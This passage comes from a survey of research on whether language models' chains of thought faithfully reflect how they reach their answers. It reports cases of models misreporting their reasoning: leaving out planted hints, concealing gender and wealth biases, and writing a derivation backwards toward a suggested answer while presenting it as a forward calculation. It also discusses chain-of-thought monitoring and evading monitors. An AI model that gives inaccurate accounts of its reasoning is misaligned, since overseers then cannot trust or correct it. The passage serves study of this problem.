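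Barez and colleagues take a low mention rate in the hint test as evidence of unfaithful chains, but they point out that a high rate doesn't show that the other steps had any effect, or that the chain names every important cause. Researchers know which hint to look for because they planted it, but ordinary prompts contain influences that nobody has listed. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, found signs of such influences without planting anything. They asked models whether X is bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y is bigger than X. Models sometimes answered yes to both, with a coherent-looking argument each time. Something other than the stated argument was probably favouring "yes", but this test can't identify it.

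### Leaving an influence out and misreporting it

People also leave things out when they explain their decisions. Someone who has rented a flat might mention the price and the light but not the friendly agent, perhaps without realising that the agent made a difference. Most people would call that explanation selective rather than false. A commenter on the online essay *unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* credits it with exposing the hint test's assumption that a chain of thought should mention any information that influences the answer. If that assumption is too demanding, a low mention rate may show only that chains are selective.

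This is a good objection to any demand for a full list of influences, but it has less force against the hint test. The test keeps only the cases in which the answer changed, so the hint decided the outcome unless the change happened by chance. Someone who reads an argument for C that doesn't mention the professor would expect the model to choose C without the professor's opinion too, but in the first run it didn't. Mentioning the opinion would have corrected that expectation. Barez and colleagues similarly ask for critical causes, not for every computation.

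Some chains leave out the hint and also give a false account of how the model reached its answer. In a case that Barez and colleagues take from research on the internal workings of language models, a prompt posed a trigonometry problem and suggested that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation that reached 4 through an intermediate value of 0.8. Analysis of its internal activations indicated that it had worked backwards, choosing 0.8 because that value would lead to 4, although the chain presents the steps as a forward calculation. The hint test can't distinguish this chain from one that gives genuine reasons and omits only the hint, because it counts both as failures to mention the hint.

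### Chains that carry a hint without naming it

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint test counts incomplete explanations as unfaithful. They gave five models three kinds of hint: a professor's opinion, metadata, and black squares that marked an option. They then applied two other metrics to the chains that did not mention the hint. One replaces the whole chain with an ellipsis and checks whether the answer changes. The other trains the model to forget individual reasoning steps and checks whether the answer it gives without a chain changes. The table adds up their counts over all tasks and hints. The percentages in the last two columns are shares of the chains that each metric could assess.

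| Model | Answers changed to the hint | No mention of the hint | Passed the ellipsis test | Passed the forgetting test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 4,910 | 4,570 | 1,108 of 4,570 (24%) | 809 of 3,155 (26%) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 755 | 745 | 302 of 745 (41%) | 304 of 400 (76%) |
| Llama 3 8B | 2,538 | 2,503 | 132 of 273 (48%) | 94 of 122 (77%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 987 | 890 | 32 of 890 (4%) | – |
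| Qwen 3 32B | 673 | 593 | 151 of 587 (26%) | – |

The two highest pass rates come from small models. One of them, for Llama 3 8B, covers only 122 of the model's 2,503 chains, largely because many of the others were empty or degenerate. For the largest model, hardly any of the chains that failed the hint test passed the ellipsis test. With metadata hints, one of 659 did.

A high pass rate on the other metrics would not contradict the hint test, because those metrics measure whether the answer depends on the chain, while the hint test measures whether the chain is complete. Zaman and Srivastava regard a chain that affects the answer but leaves out the hint as incomplete, not unfaithful. Barez and colleagues, who count completeness as part of faithfulness, would call it unfaithful. Much of this disagreement is about what "unfaithful" means. Barez and colleagues also reply that even if some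 tests overstate the problem, any notable degree of unfaithfulness is a risk.

Some of the answers may have changed for reasons other than the hint. On one set of school science questions, between 2.9% and 4.0% of answers switched to the option marked with black squares, which is within the range that Chua and Evans attributed to chance and wording. Zaman and Srivastava used each model's most probable output in this test, which removes most of the randomness but not the sensitivity to wording. Their finding that almost no chains mention the black squares is therefore weak evidence of unfaithfulness on those questions.

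The judge was also unreliable. On 100 hand-labelled cases, it had a precision of 36% and a recall of 31%, so it missed more than two-thirds of the real acknowledgments. Its false positives partly offset these misses, so its total count was more accurate than its individual decisions. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the two metrics on chains that contained no hint-related words, and the overall pattern held.

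They also tested whether models would mention the hint if they had more chances. They generated 128 chains per question and kept the n chains that ended in the hinted answer, of which c mentioned the hint. The probability that at least one of k chains drawn from these mentions it is

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For Gemma with the professor's opinion, this came close to 0.9 at k = 16. Zaman and Srivastava take the rise as a sign that omissions often reflect compression rather than unfaithfulness. But the formula can't fall as k grows, and it rises quickly even when mentions are rare. With 100 chains of which 10 mention the hint, faithful@16 is already 84%, while someone who reads a single chain has a 10% chance of seeing the hint. The small increases for metadata and black squares show mainly that chains almost never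 mentioned those hints.

Their best evidence comes from swapping chains of thought between prompts. They took chains that the model had written from prompts containing the hint, but that never mentioned it, and measured how these chains affected the probability of the hinted answer. The numbers below are invented.

| Prompt | Chain of thought | Probability of the hinted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Without the hint | Written without the hint | 0.10 |
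| With the hint | Written without the hint | 0.30 |
| Without the hint | Written with the hint | 0.55 |

Adding the hint to the prompt while keeping the old chain raises the probability by 0.20, which is the direct effect. Keeping the original prompt and inserting the new chain raises it by 0.45, which is the indirect effect. The prompt in the third row doesn't contain the hint, so any increase there must come from the text of the chain.

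When the hint was the professor's opinion, the indirect effect was reliably above zero in all three small models on all three tasks. It was larger than the direct effect for Llama 3 8B on two tasks and smaller for Gemma on two. When the hint was metadata that gave away the answer, the direct effect was usually larger. Qwen's indirect effect was negative with the metadata hint, meaning its new chains of thought made the hinted answer less likely.

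These results show that a hint can influence an answer through a chain of thought that never mentions it. In one example, the chain reinterpreted an "electrical path" as a physical path that must not be blocked, which made the hinted answer look reasonable. The answer followed partly from this argument, so the chain was not just a justification written afterwards, but a reader could not tell that the hint had prompted the reinterpretation.

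A chain of thought could mention the hint without affecting the answer. For example, a model might write that a professor favours C but get its answer directly from the prompt, so it would have given the same answer without the chain. The mention rate would still count that chain as a success.

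## Whether the answer depends on the written reasoning

Researchers test whether a chain of thought affects the answer by editing its text, much as a concept intervention changes a score in a bottleneck model. Unlike the bottleneck model's final predictor, however, a language model still has the original question as input.

### Four edits and what they rule out

Most edit tests are versions of four that Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) described in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They used a 175-billion-parameter model trained as a helpful assistant and sampled 100 chains for each question in eight multiple-choice tests. The chains averaged four sentences. Each edit looks for a different way in which the text could fail to explain the answer:

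- Cutting the chain short: the researchers kept none of the sentences, then one, then two, and asked for an answer each time. If the model already gives its final answer after one sentence, the remaining sentences probably justify a decision it had made.
- Inserting a mistake: another model rewrote one sentence to contain an error, and the original model continued from there. If the answer follows the error, the model was using the text.
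- Rewording: a model that couldn't see the question paraphrased the beginning of the chain, and the original model continued. If accuracy falls, the exact wording may have carried information that a reader can't see.
- Filler: rows of dots replaced the whole chain. If accuracy rises with the number of dots, the model benefits from the extra computation and not from what it writes.

In one question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model correctly multiplied the two figures and chose 7.2%. When the inserted mistake changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%.

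Rewording barely changed accuracy. Dots did not raise it on any task and slightly lowered it on some. So for this model, neither information hidden in the wording nor extra computing time explained why chains helped. The effects of the other two edits varied widely between tasks. The table shows six of the eight tasks. Its two middle columns give the approximate share of answers that changed, averaged over all the places where the researchers cut the chain or inserted a mistake.

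| Task | Chain cut short | Mistake inserted | Accuracy without and with a chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra problems) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28%, 43% |
| LogiQA (logic questions) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42%, 43% |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68%, 71% |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71%, 66% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82%, 84% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96%, 96% |

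A model's answers can depend on its chain of thought without becoming much more accurate. On LogiQA, the chain often changed the answer but raised accuracy by only one point, and on HellaSwag it lowered accuracy.

Lanham and colleagues then compared models of different sizes by checking how often their answers differed with and without a chain of reasoning. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter one. On addition problems with 2 to 16 numbers, answers also changed less often for larger models and easier problems. This is probably because a model that can answer directly needs the chain less. Models smaller than 13 billion parameters gained little or nothing from writing chains on the standard tasks, so dependence on the chain did not always fall as size increased.

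These results come from 2023 assistants that wrote a few sentences of reasoning. Reasoning models write far more, and their training rewards answers that follow long chains of reasoning, so the figures are more useful as a historical record than as estimates for current systems.

### What an unchanged answer can mean

Suppose a ticket costs £6, the booking fee is £3, and the question asks for the total price of two tickets. The model's chain begins "Two tickets cost £12", and a researcher changes this to "Two tickets cost £14". The model then continues in one of four ways.

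| Continuation | Answer | Use of the edited sentence |
|---|---|---|
| "Adding the fee gives £17." | £17 | Followed it |
| "Adding the fee gives £17." | £15 | Ignored the text |
| "That should be £12, so the total is £15." | £15 | Read it and corrected it |
| "Adding the fee gives £15." | £15 | Unclear |

A test that scores only the answer gives the last three cases the same score. But a model that corrects the error must have read the sentence closely enough to find it, which is what someone checking the reasoning would want. Reading the continuation shows whether the model openly corrected the error or ignored the chain. This doesn't help with the last case, where the model may have noticed the error without saying so or may never have used the sentence.

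A small model can learn either to use its written reasoning or to ignore it, depending on how often that reasoning is wrong in the training data. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) describes small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, trained on arithmetic-like problems with one written reasoning step. When errors in that step were rare in the training data, editing the step changed the solution. Above a critical error rate, edits had little effect, which makes sense because a step that is often wrong is a poor guide to the solution. During one phase of training, the model also became temporarily less certain as it resolved conflicting information in the chain, which suggests an implicit form of checking.

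A changed answer also needs careful interpretation. The model doesn't normally read half a chain or a row of dots before answering, so the unfamiliar text may itself cause the change. Lanham and colleagues suggest this explanation for the small drops in accuracy when dots replace the reasoning.

Some later tests measure confidence as well as, or instead of, the final choice. If an edit lowers the probability of the original answer from 0.95 to 0.60, the answer stays the same but the text evidently had an effect. In *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ye, Loffgren and colleagues corrupt one step at a time and measure the drop in confidence on a standardised scale. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) reports their finding that steps stopped influencing the answer about 70–85% of the way through the chain. Confidence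 scores pick up weaker effects, but they also can't show whether the model corrected an error or ignored the text.

### Unlearning a step

Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, introduced the forgetting test that Zaman and Srivastava later used on chains that omitted a hint. They leave the text alone and train a separate copy of the model to forget each step, with a constraint that limits how far the rest of its behaviour can shift. Let y be the original answer, y⁽ⁱ⁾ the answer after the model has unlearned step i, and T the number of steps. The original score is

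F = 1 if y⁽ⁱ⁾ ≠ y for at least one step i, and F = 0 otherwise

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, use a graded version, the share of steps that change the answer:

F_cont = (1/T) Σ_i 1[y⁽ⁱ⁾ ≠ y]

An invented example is the chain "Whales are mammals. Mammals breathe air. So whales breathe air." If unlearning the second sentence makes the model answer that whales don't breathe air, and unlearning either of the others doesn't, F is 1 and F_cont is 1/3.

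The original score favours long chains, because a chain passes if unlearning any one of its steps changes the answer. If unlearning each step had a 5% chance of changing the answer by accident, a chain of 20 steps would pass 64% of the time.

The altered model answers without writing a chain, so the test covers only questions that the original model answered the same way with and without one, as Zaman and Srivastava note. This excludes cases in which writing the chain changed the answer. A model that never read its own text could still pass if it answered from the same facts that the text states. Unlearning therefore provides little evidence about whether the answer depends on the written words. It is closer to a test of name accuracy, because it checks whether the model uses the knowledge in a sentence.

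The method also can't detect an influence that the chain never mentions, such as an unacknowledged hint. Sun, Wang and colleagues point out that it works badly for mathematics and code, because it lowers the probability of an informative word in the step. Suppressing "12", for example, doesn't erase one particular multiplication and may damage many unrelated ones.

### Necessary steps and sufficient steps

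Changing a model's weights requires access to them, which the companies behind most leading models don't give. Basu and Chakraborty proposed a test that needs only the ability to send prompts. They remove one sentence of the reasoning at a time to see whether the answer changes (necessity), and they present each sentence alone to see whether the model still gives its original answer (sufficiency). For a chain of n steps:

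Nec = (1/n) Σ_i 1[answer without step i ≠ y]

Suf = (1/n) Σ_i 1[answer with only step i = y]

Score = Nec × (1 − Suf)

For a film review that read "very, very slow", GPT-5.4 wrote five steps. The answer stayed "negative" when any one step was removed, and any one step alone was enough to produce it, so the score was 0. MiniMax-M2.5 wrote nine steps. Four were necessary, and three were not sufficient on their own, so the score was 4/9 × 3/9, or 0.15.

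Basu and Chakraborty tested 16 models on up to six tasks. The table shows results for seven of the models on sentiment (deciding whether a review is positive) and school mathematics.

| Model | Sentiment: necessity | Sufficiency | Score | Mathematics: necessity | Sufficiency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 98.2% | 0.000 | 8.8% | 80.3% | 0.017 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 91.4% | 0.013 | 4.8% | 88.7% | 0.005 |
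| Kimi-K2.5 | 16.5% | 79.5% | 0.034 | 1.4% | 90.9% | 0.001 |
| Grok-4, reasoning mode | 1.4% | 96.8% | 0.000 | 15.7% | 83.1% | 0.027 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 37.1% | 60.7% | 0.146 | 28.4% | 70.5% | 0.084 |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 35.6% | 40.0% | 0.214 | 92.5% | 6.7% | 0.863 |
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 1.6% | 0.869 | 87.5% | 1.7% | 0.860 |

Basu and Chakraborty sort the results into three modes. They call reasoning genuine if the chain raises accuracy and individual steps matter, scaffolding if the chain raises accuracy but no particular step matters, and decorative if neither is true. Of 22 combinations of model and task, seven were genuine, six scaffolding and nine decorative. No combination had steps that mattered without a gain in accuracy, which they take as support for their scheme. The 2023 LogiQA results seem to show steps that mattered without such a gain, although the edits were different.

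A low necessity score doesn't justify the word "decorative". In the paper's opening medical example, the last of 11 steps names the diagnosis and gives the answer, "B". If an earlier step is removed but the last one stays in the prompt, the model can copy the answer from it, even if it originally needed every step to reach that answer. Lanham and colleagues reworded only the beginnings of reasoning chains for this reason.

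Repetition causes a similar problem. If two sentences each contain enough information for the answer, removing either one changes nothing, so both count as unnecessary. Basu and Chakraborty reply that a model with k independent routes to its answer has a necessity of at most 1/k, so GPT-5.4's 0.1% would imply at least 1,000 routes, which is absurd for a film review. But this reverses the inequality. If 0.1% is at most 1/k, then k is at most 1,000, so a model with only two routes could also have a necessity of 0.1%.

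There is a different reason to doubt the highest scores. Sentiment has only two possible answers, so a model that guessed would match its original answer about half the time. Given one reasoning step, o4-mini matched its original answer 1.6% of the time. Either it reversed its judgement almost every time or, more plausibly, it often returned something that the researchers' program didn't recognise as an answer. Such failures would raise necessity and lower sufficiency, producing a score near 1.

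The same suspicion applies to Kimi-K2.5, which scored 0% on sentiment under three different instructions to answer without reasoning. Basu and Chakraborty conclude that the model can't do the task without a chain of thought, but random guessing would score about 50%.

They attribute genuine reasoning to reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. Part of the evidence is circular because, as they concede, xAI has not disclosed how it trained Grok-4's reasoning mode, and they classified that mode by its behaviour. They also cite Han and colleagues, who found that standard reinforcement learning for correct answers reduced faithfulness by 10 to 14 points.

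Comparisons within one model are safer because they hold the training fixed. In an experiment with artificial tasks, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Opus and GPT-OSS-120B had necessity scores of 8%, 3% and 18% on reviews with a single cue. The scores rose to 28%, 35% and 30% on reviews with conflicting cues, such as terrible acting but a beautiful story. This makes sense if low necessity often reflects repetition. Every sentence of the reasoning repeats the same point when a review has only one cue, but when the cues conflict, a sentence about the story can change the answer.

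Prompting a model to rely on its written steps doesn't make its answer depend on them. When Basu and Chakraborty told DeepSeek-V3.2 to explain why each step was necessary, it wrote about five more steps per chain, but necessity rose only from 14.1% to 15.4%.

### Solving problems without writing the steps

A standard language model performs a fixed number of operations in sequence before it produces each token. If a problem needs a longer sequence, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. The text is then part of the computation, and changing it should change the answer. A model that can perform more operations before each token can do more of the reasoning without writing it down.

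In November 2026, OpenAI published a study of how its models had changed in this respect between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. The business magazine Inc. Russia reports that the newer systems can increasingly solve complex problems without writing out the intermediate steps in detail. OpenAI's researchers linked this to greater capability, but also to architecture, training methods and the wish to save computation.

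Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* describes one such change in architecture, which lets models do more computation before generating each token of the chain. In the ticket problem, a model with little computation per token might have to write "£12" before it could add the fee. A model with more computation per token could do both operations before writing anything, then write only "£15", or include "£12" even though it didn't need to. Real models can do this sum without writing the intermediate step, but the same difference applies to harder problems nearer their limits.

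Computing costs also give companies a reason to choose models that are harder to monitor. OpenAI found earlier that a fairly small model with a long chain can sometimes match a more powerful model with a short one, according to Inc. Russia. The small model is easier to monitor, but its long chain takes more computation, which is expensive for a company that handles millions of requests.

All of this weakens the reason to expect the answer to depend on the text. If a model can't solve a problem without writing out steps, the text must contain something the answer needs. Once the model can solve it without them, the answer may still depend on the text but doesn't have to, just as someone who can add in their head may still work from figures on paper. Showing that the model ignores the steps therefore requires an edit test on the chain in question.

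The study also found no evidence of deliberate concealment. In separate trials, models with more control over what they wrote in their chains of thought were no better at evading monitoring. The researchers treat such abilities as indirect indicators of risk, and recommend checking actions, results and internal processes as well as the text.

OpenAI is concerned here with monitorability, which is how reliably a reader can detect a property of a model's behaviour, such as a mistake or a plan to cheat, from the model's reasoning and actions. Monitorability doesn't require faithfulness, since a chain of thought in which the model states a plan to cheat is useful for monitoring even if most of the other sentences had no effect on the answer.

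OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives the example of a model that states its intention to cheat, which makes it more monitorable than one that leaves the intention out. OpenAI's earlier *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reported that monitoring chains of thought can be far more effective at catching misbehaviour than monitoring actions and outputs alone. *Monitoring Monitorability*, also from OpenAI, adds that monitors did better when they could also read the model's reasoning about follow-up questions. This reasoning can help a monitor even though it comes after the behaviour and so can't have caused it.

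### Training for one test and measuring the others

If the tests all measured one property, a model trained to do better on any of them should improve on the rest. Sun, Wang and colleagues tried this with a framework called FaithMATE. For each question, a model wrote several chains, and one metric scored them. The researchers then trained the model to imitate the chain with the highest score or, in a method that worked better, to prefer it to the one with the lowest. Afterwards they measured the change on every metric:

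δ(i, j) = score on metric j after training for metric i − score on metric j before training

They used three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, questions from OpenBookQA and LogiQA, and six metrics: the four edits, unlearning, and CC-SHAP, which compares the question words that mattered for the answer with those that mattered for the chain. After each edit, they recorded how far the probability of the original answer fell. A large fall after the cut, the mistake or the dots counts as faithful, while rewording should ideally leave the probability unchanged.

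Training a model for one edit test improved its score on a different edit test in 45 of 72 cases on OpenBookQA and 51 of 72 on LogiQA. If training had no effect, about 36 of 72 would be expected to improve. Scores on the cutting and dots tests rose most often, each in 28 of 36 cases. Scores on the rewording test rose in only 19 of 36, close to chance, and training on inserted mistakes lowered them in 8 of 12. Sun, Wang and colleagues suggest that the two goals conflict, because a model trained to react to changes in its text may also react to changes that don't affect the meaning.

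Training for the unlearning score improved the other metrics more consistently, in 24 of 30 cases on OpenBookQA and 23 of 25 on LogiQA, though the LogiQA count excludes one configuration in which training went badly. Training for an edit test improved the unlearning score in 40 of 48 cases. The gains were small, averaging 0.020 with the better training method and 0.013 with plain imitation, on scales that mostly run from −1 to 1.

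Merging the weights of two trained models had a much larger effect. In Llama 3.1 8B, merging the model trained on cutting with the one trained on dots raised the score for cutting from 0.12 to 0.38 and the score for dots from 0.15 to 0.38. The score for rewording moved further from its ideal of zero, from −0.022 to −0.040.

One of their examples shows why a higher score may not mean a more faithful chain. The question is which option is a good strategy for improving health, and the correct answer is a spa trip. Before training, the model chose it but wrote that a spa's benefits might not amount to better health. After training, it wrote that a spa trip implies rest, which promotes health. The new chain supports the answer, so cutting it would probably do more damage. The text now gives a better argument for the choice, which also makes the text more plausible, but the example doesn't show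 that the model now reaches its choice by that argument.

Basu and Chakraborty's proposed training method has a related weakness. It rewards a model when removing a step changes the answer, so a model could earn that reward by becoming easy to confuse.

### Tests with known answers

Metrics can agree and all be wrong, and Sun, Wang and colleagues don't claim otherwise. Testing a metric properly requires chains whose faithfulness is known in advance. Zaman and Srivastava proposed such a test, called causal diagnosticity, in 2025, before their paper on unmentioned hints. They edit facts stored in a model to construct pairs of chains, one faithful and one unfaithful, and check whether a metric scores the faithful chain higher.

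Suppose, as an invented example, that an edit makes a model treat whales as fish, and the model then says whales lay eggs. A chain of thought matches the altered model if it derives this answer from "whales are fish", but not if it derives it from some other false premise. The check is only as reliable as the edit, because the model may still be using information it had before the edit.

Zaman and Srivastava found that measurements are more reliable when the filler text has no repetition, so their later work replaces a chain of thought with a single ellipsis rather than a long row of dots.

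Shen et al. (2026) built a larger collection, *FaithCoT-Bench*, and used it to evaluate eleven ways of detecting unfaithful chains, including edits, probability scores and language models acting as judges. Unfaithful chains were harder to detect in subjects that require a lot of knowledge and with more advanced models.

The most discouraging results come from *Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness* (Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva, 2026), which introduces tasks whose output reveals which intermediate steps must have occurred. For example, researchers could give a model a random code for every city and ask for the code of Australia's capital. A model that answers with Canberra's code must have identified Canberra, because it could hardly have guessed the code. If the model wrote in its chain of thought that the capital is Sydney, the chain is unfaithful, even if the rest of it looks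 sensible.

They labeled 3,066 chains from ten models on 13 such tasks and used them to evaluate the leading metrics. Most metrics did little better than chance, were biased towards one verdict, and got worse as chains grew longer. The best metric for whole chains had an area under the ROC curve of 0.70, compared with 0.50 for guessing. A different metric was best for single steps, at 0.59. Neither did well across settings, and both took a lot of computation.

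If the scores follow bell curves of equal width and half of the cases are faithful, the best possible threshold would correctly classify about 64% of chains and 56% of steps. That accuracy is too low to judge any one explanation, but the scores might still reveal a large difference between two models over thousands of chains.

The labels in these tasks record whether the written steps match the steps that must have taken place. An edit test could measure dependence perfectly and still predict these labels badly, because a model can write the right steps after computing them internally, and the answer will then survive any edit. The answer can also depend heavily on a sentence that misdescribes what the model did. Gur-Arieh and colleagues regard a step's importance and its faithfulness as separate properties. Their results are therefore evidence against using an edit test to measure faithfulness,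 but they do not show how well it measures dependence.

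## Checking stated reasons against the measured effect of each concept

Hint tests check for one planted influence, but an ordinary question contains many, and an explanation usually cites only some of them. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) measured how much each influence affected the answer and compared this with how often the explanations cited it.

Matton and colleagues open with an example in which they asked GPT-3.5 which of two applicants was better qualified to be a nurse. One was an intelligent, compassionate man of 54, and the other was a woman of 26 who enjoyed helping people and was good at solving problems. The model chose the woman in 74 of 100 responses. When they swapped only the applicants' genders, the model chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, in 70 of 100 responses. In its written reasoning, the model cited traits or skills in more than four-fifths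 of responses and age in well over half, but it never mentioned gender.

### From a question to a score

The full method has six steps:

1. A second language model, GPT-4o, lists the concepts in the question, such as the applicants' ages, and sorts them into categories such as "identity" and "behavior".
2. GPT-4o rewrites the question so that one concept has a different value, or is missing, and the rest stays the same.
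3. The model under test answers the original and each rewritten question 50 times, reasoning in writing before each answer.
4. A statistical model estimates how much each change shifted the answers.
5. GPT-4o reads the reasoning and records which concepts it presents as influences on the answer.
6. The researchers compare the effects from step 4 with the citations from step 5.

Let x be the original question and x′ a copy in which concept C has changed. The causal concept effect is

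CE(C) = the average, over all changes to C, of Σ_y P(y | x′) log [P(y | x′) / P(y | x)]

where y runs over the possible answers. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the change leaves the answer probabilities as they were and grows as they move apart. With natural logarithms, the gender swap in the nursing example has an effect of 0.70 × log(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 × log(0.30/0.74), or 0.42.

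The explanation-implied effect, EE(C), is the share of responses whose reasoning presents C as an influence, averaged over the original and changed questions. For gender it was zero. The faithfulness score for a question is the Pearson correlation between the two lists:

F(x) = correlation of CE and EE across the concepts in x

The score is 1 if citations rise exactly in line with effects, and negative if the model tends to cite the concepts with the smallest effects.

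Fifty answers give only a rough estimate of any one effect, and a correlation across three or four concepts is even rougher. Matton and colleagues therefore use Bayesian hierarchical models, which combine data across questions to estimate the result for each one. They assume that concepts in the same category have effects of similar size throughout a dataset, although the direction can differ. If gender affects the answers to many hiring questions, for instance, the estimate for a new question starts from the assumption that gender matters there too. They estimate the correlations with a similar model. Combining the data makes the estimates steadier, but it also moves the score for an unusual question toward the average.

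### What the explanations hid

Matton and colleagues tested three models, all from 2024 or earlier, on two sets of 30 questions. The first set comes from a social bias benchmark that Turpin and colleagues had adapted by adding weak evidence a model could use to justify a biased choice. The second comes from medical licensing exams. The table gives the average faithfulness scores, with 90% credible intervals in brackets.

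| Model | Social bias questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

GPT-3.5, the oldest model, has the highest score on both sets, but the intervals overlap so much that the ranking is uncertain. The results for single concepts are more informative. In one question, a rich man and a low-income man help with a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with the measurements while the rich man double-checks the oven temperature. The model is asked who is generally incompetent and can answer "undetermined."

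| Concept | GPT-3.5: effect, cited | GPT-4o: effect, cited | Claude: effect, cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks the men were doing | 0.37, 100% | 0.03, 100% | 0.03, 55% |
| Activity they signed up for | 0.04, 2% | 0.03, 0% | 0.03, 0% |
| Their wealth | 0.28, 2% | 0.64, 0% | 0.03, 10% |
| Faithfulness score | 0.72 | −0.34 | 0.45 |

All three models almost always answered "undetermined", and the GPT models explained that the behavior was ambiguous. But when GPT-4o removed mention of the men's wealth from the question, both GPT models often chose the man who asked for help. His behavior was just as ambiguous as before, so ambiguity can't have been the whole reason for declining to choose. Matton and colleagues attribute the pattern to safety training, which teaches models to avoid judgements about social groups. They say earlier work on these questions had not reported this kind of hidden influence.

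Swapping the men's wealth showed a second hidden influence on GPT-3.5, which was more than twice as likely to choose the man who asked for help when he was described as rich. Its reasoning never mentioned wealth. Across the dataset, hidden caution was more pronounced in GPT-4o, and hidden bias was more common in GPT-3.5. Matton and colleagues point out that the model with the best score may therefore make the more harmful kind of omission. Prompting the models to avoid stereotypes did not make their explanations more faithful.

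Claude's score of 0.45 on this question means little, because none of the three concepts had much effect on its answer and there was almost nothing for an explanation to get right or wrong. The correlation is a weak measure in such cases because the method rescales the effects within each question before comparing them, which gives tiny differences the same weight as large ones. The credible interval is wide, from −0.18 to 1.00. The hierarchical model also pulls scores toward the average. The plain correlation between GPT-4o's rounded figures is −0.50, and the model moves it to −0.34.

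On the medical questions, the researchers only removed concepts, because it is hard to say how a small change in a test result should affect the answer. In one case, a 19-year-old who denies being underweight collapses at cheerleading practice and later refuses fluids and meals. Claude never cited her mental status on arrival in its reasoning, though it had the largest effect of any concept (0.32). It cited her vital signs every time, although their effect was 0.07. It is less clear what the omission hid, because the effect of removing her mental status may come partly from new uncertainty. The original question describes her as alert and oriented, and without that phrase, a cautious reader might wonder whether she is confused.

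Matton and colleagues also acknowledge that GPT-4o sometimes makes mistakes when it lists or changes concepts, and that the method can fail when concepts are correlated, such as when two symptoms point to the same disease.

A high score also doesn't mean that the answer depended on the written reasoning. The method measures each concept's effect on the answer, whether or not that effect passes through the reasoning. A model that computed its answer directly from the prompt and then listed the right influences could score 1. The method mainly tests whether the cited concepts mattered and whether the explanation left out any that did.

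### A simpler version for clinical questions

Bolla and colleagues' deletion test on medical exam questions is a simpler version of this method. It counts only changed answers and doesn't need a second model to rewrite the question. But it tests only the concepts that the explanation cites, so it can't detect an uncited influence such as gender in the nursing example.

The study reports a "correctness paradox" in which deleting a cited concept changed the answer less often when the model had been right (21.2% of cases) than when it had been wrong (39.8%). Models that answered more consistently across repeated runs also had lower scores (a rank correlation of −0.47). Bolla and colleagues suggest that a model can reach the correct answer by a stable shortcut and then justify it with plausible clinical language.

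There are two less worrying explanations. An easy question often contains several findings that point to the same diagnosis, so deleting one is less likely to change the answer. Chance could also produce the link with consistency. A model that chooses one option in 70% of runs and another in 30% will give different answers in 42% of pairs of runs, even with nothing deleted. Bolla and colleagues describe no correction for this. If the deletion runs were similarly random, inconsistent models would score higher on "faithfulness" simply because their answers vary by chance.

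They also warn against treating agreement between models as confirmation. Pairs of models gave the same answer 81% of the time, but the concepts they cited overlapped by only 8.8%. A single model's cited concepts also overlapped by only 3 to 13% when it answered the same question repeatedly, so the low overlap between models is weak evidence that they reason differently.

### Counterfactuals built from the model's own reasons

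Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper that argues for training language models to be consistent with themselves, propose letting the chain of thought determine what to change. A researcher finds the factors that the chain calls decisive, writes a new prompt in which they differ, and checks whether the model's new answer fits the stated reasoning. The consistency score φ is 0 if the chain explains the difference between the two cases and −1 if it doesn't. Developers could use φ to test a model, or add it to the training objective:

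maximise [usual objective + λ × average φ]

Here λ sets the weight on consistency. Pres and colleagues present this as a proposal and give no results of their own for it.

In one response to the nursing example, GPT-3.5 wrote that problem-solving skills were mentioned only for the woman. The new prompt could give those skills to the man instead. If the model still chose the woman, its stated reason would be in doubt. But if both skills and gender mattered, moving the skills might be enough to change the answer, and the chain would pass the test without mentioning gender. Matton and colleagues' method changes gender whether or not the chain mentions it, so it would be more likely to detect this omission.

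Training on φ could also teach a model to avoid contradictions by giving cautious, unhelpful answers, a risk that Pres and colleagues discuss for consistency objectives in general. They recommend combining the consistency term with ordinary training for helpfulness, or applying it afterwards with a limit on how far the model can drift.

### Changing concepts inside the model

All these tests change the prompt. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, changed internal activations. Their models first answered a question directly, then answered it again after writing a chain of thought. At the position of the answer, a sparse autoencoder listed the features active in each run. Wang and colleagues then subtracted the features common to both runs from the activations of the direct run and measured the fall in the probability of the answer:

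Δp = P(answer) before removal − P(answer) after removal

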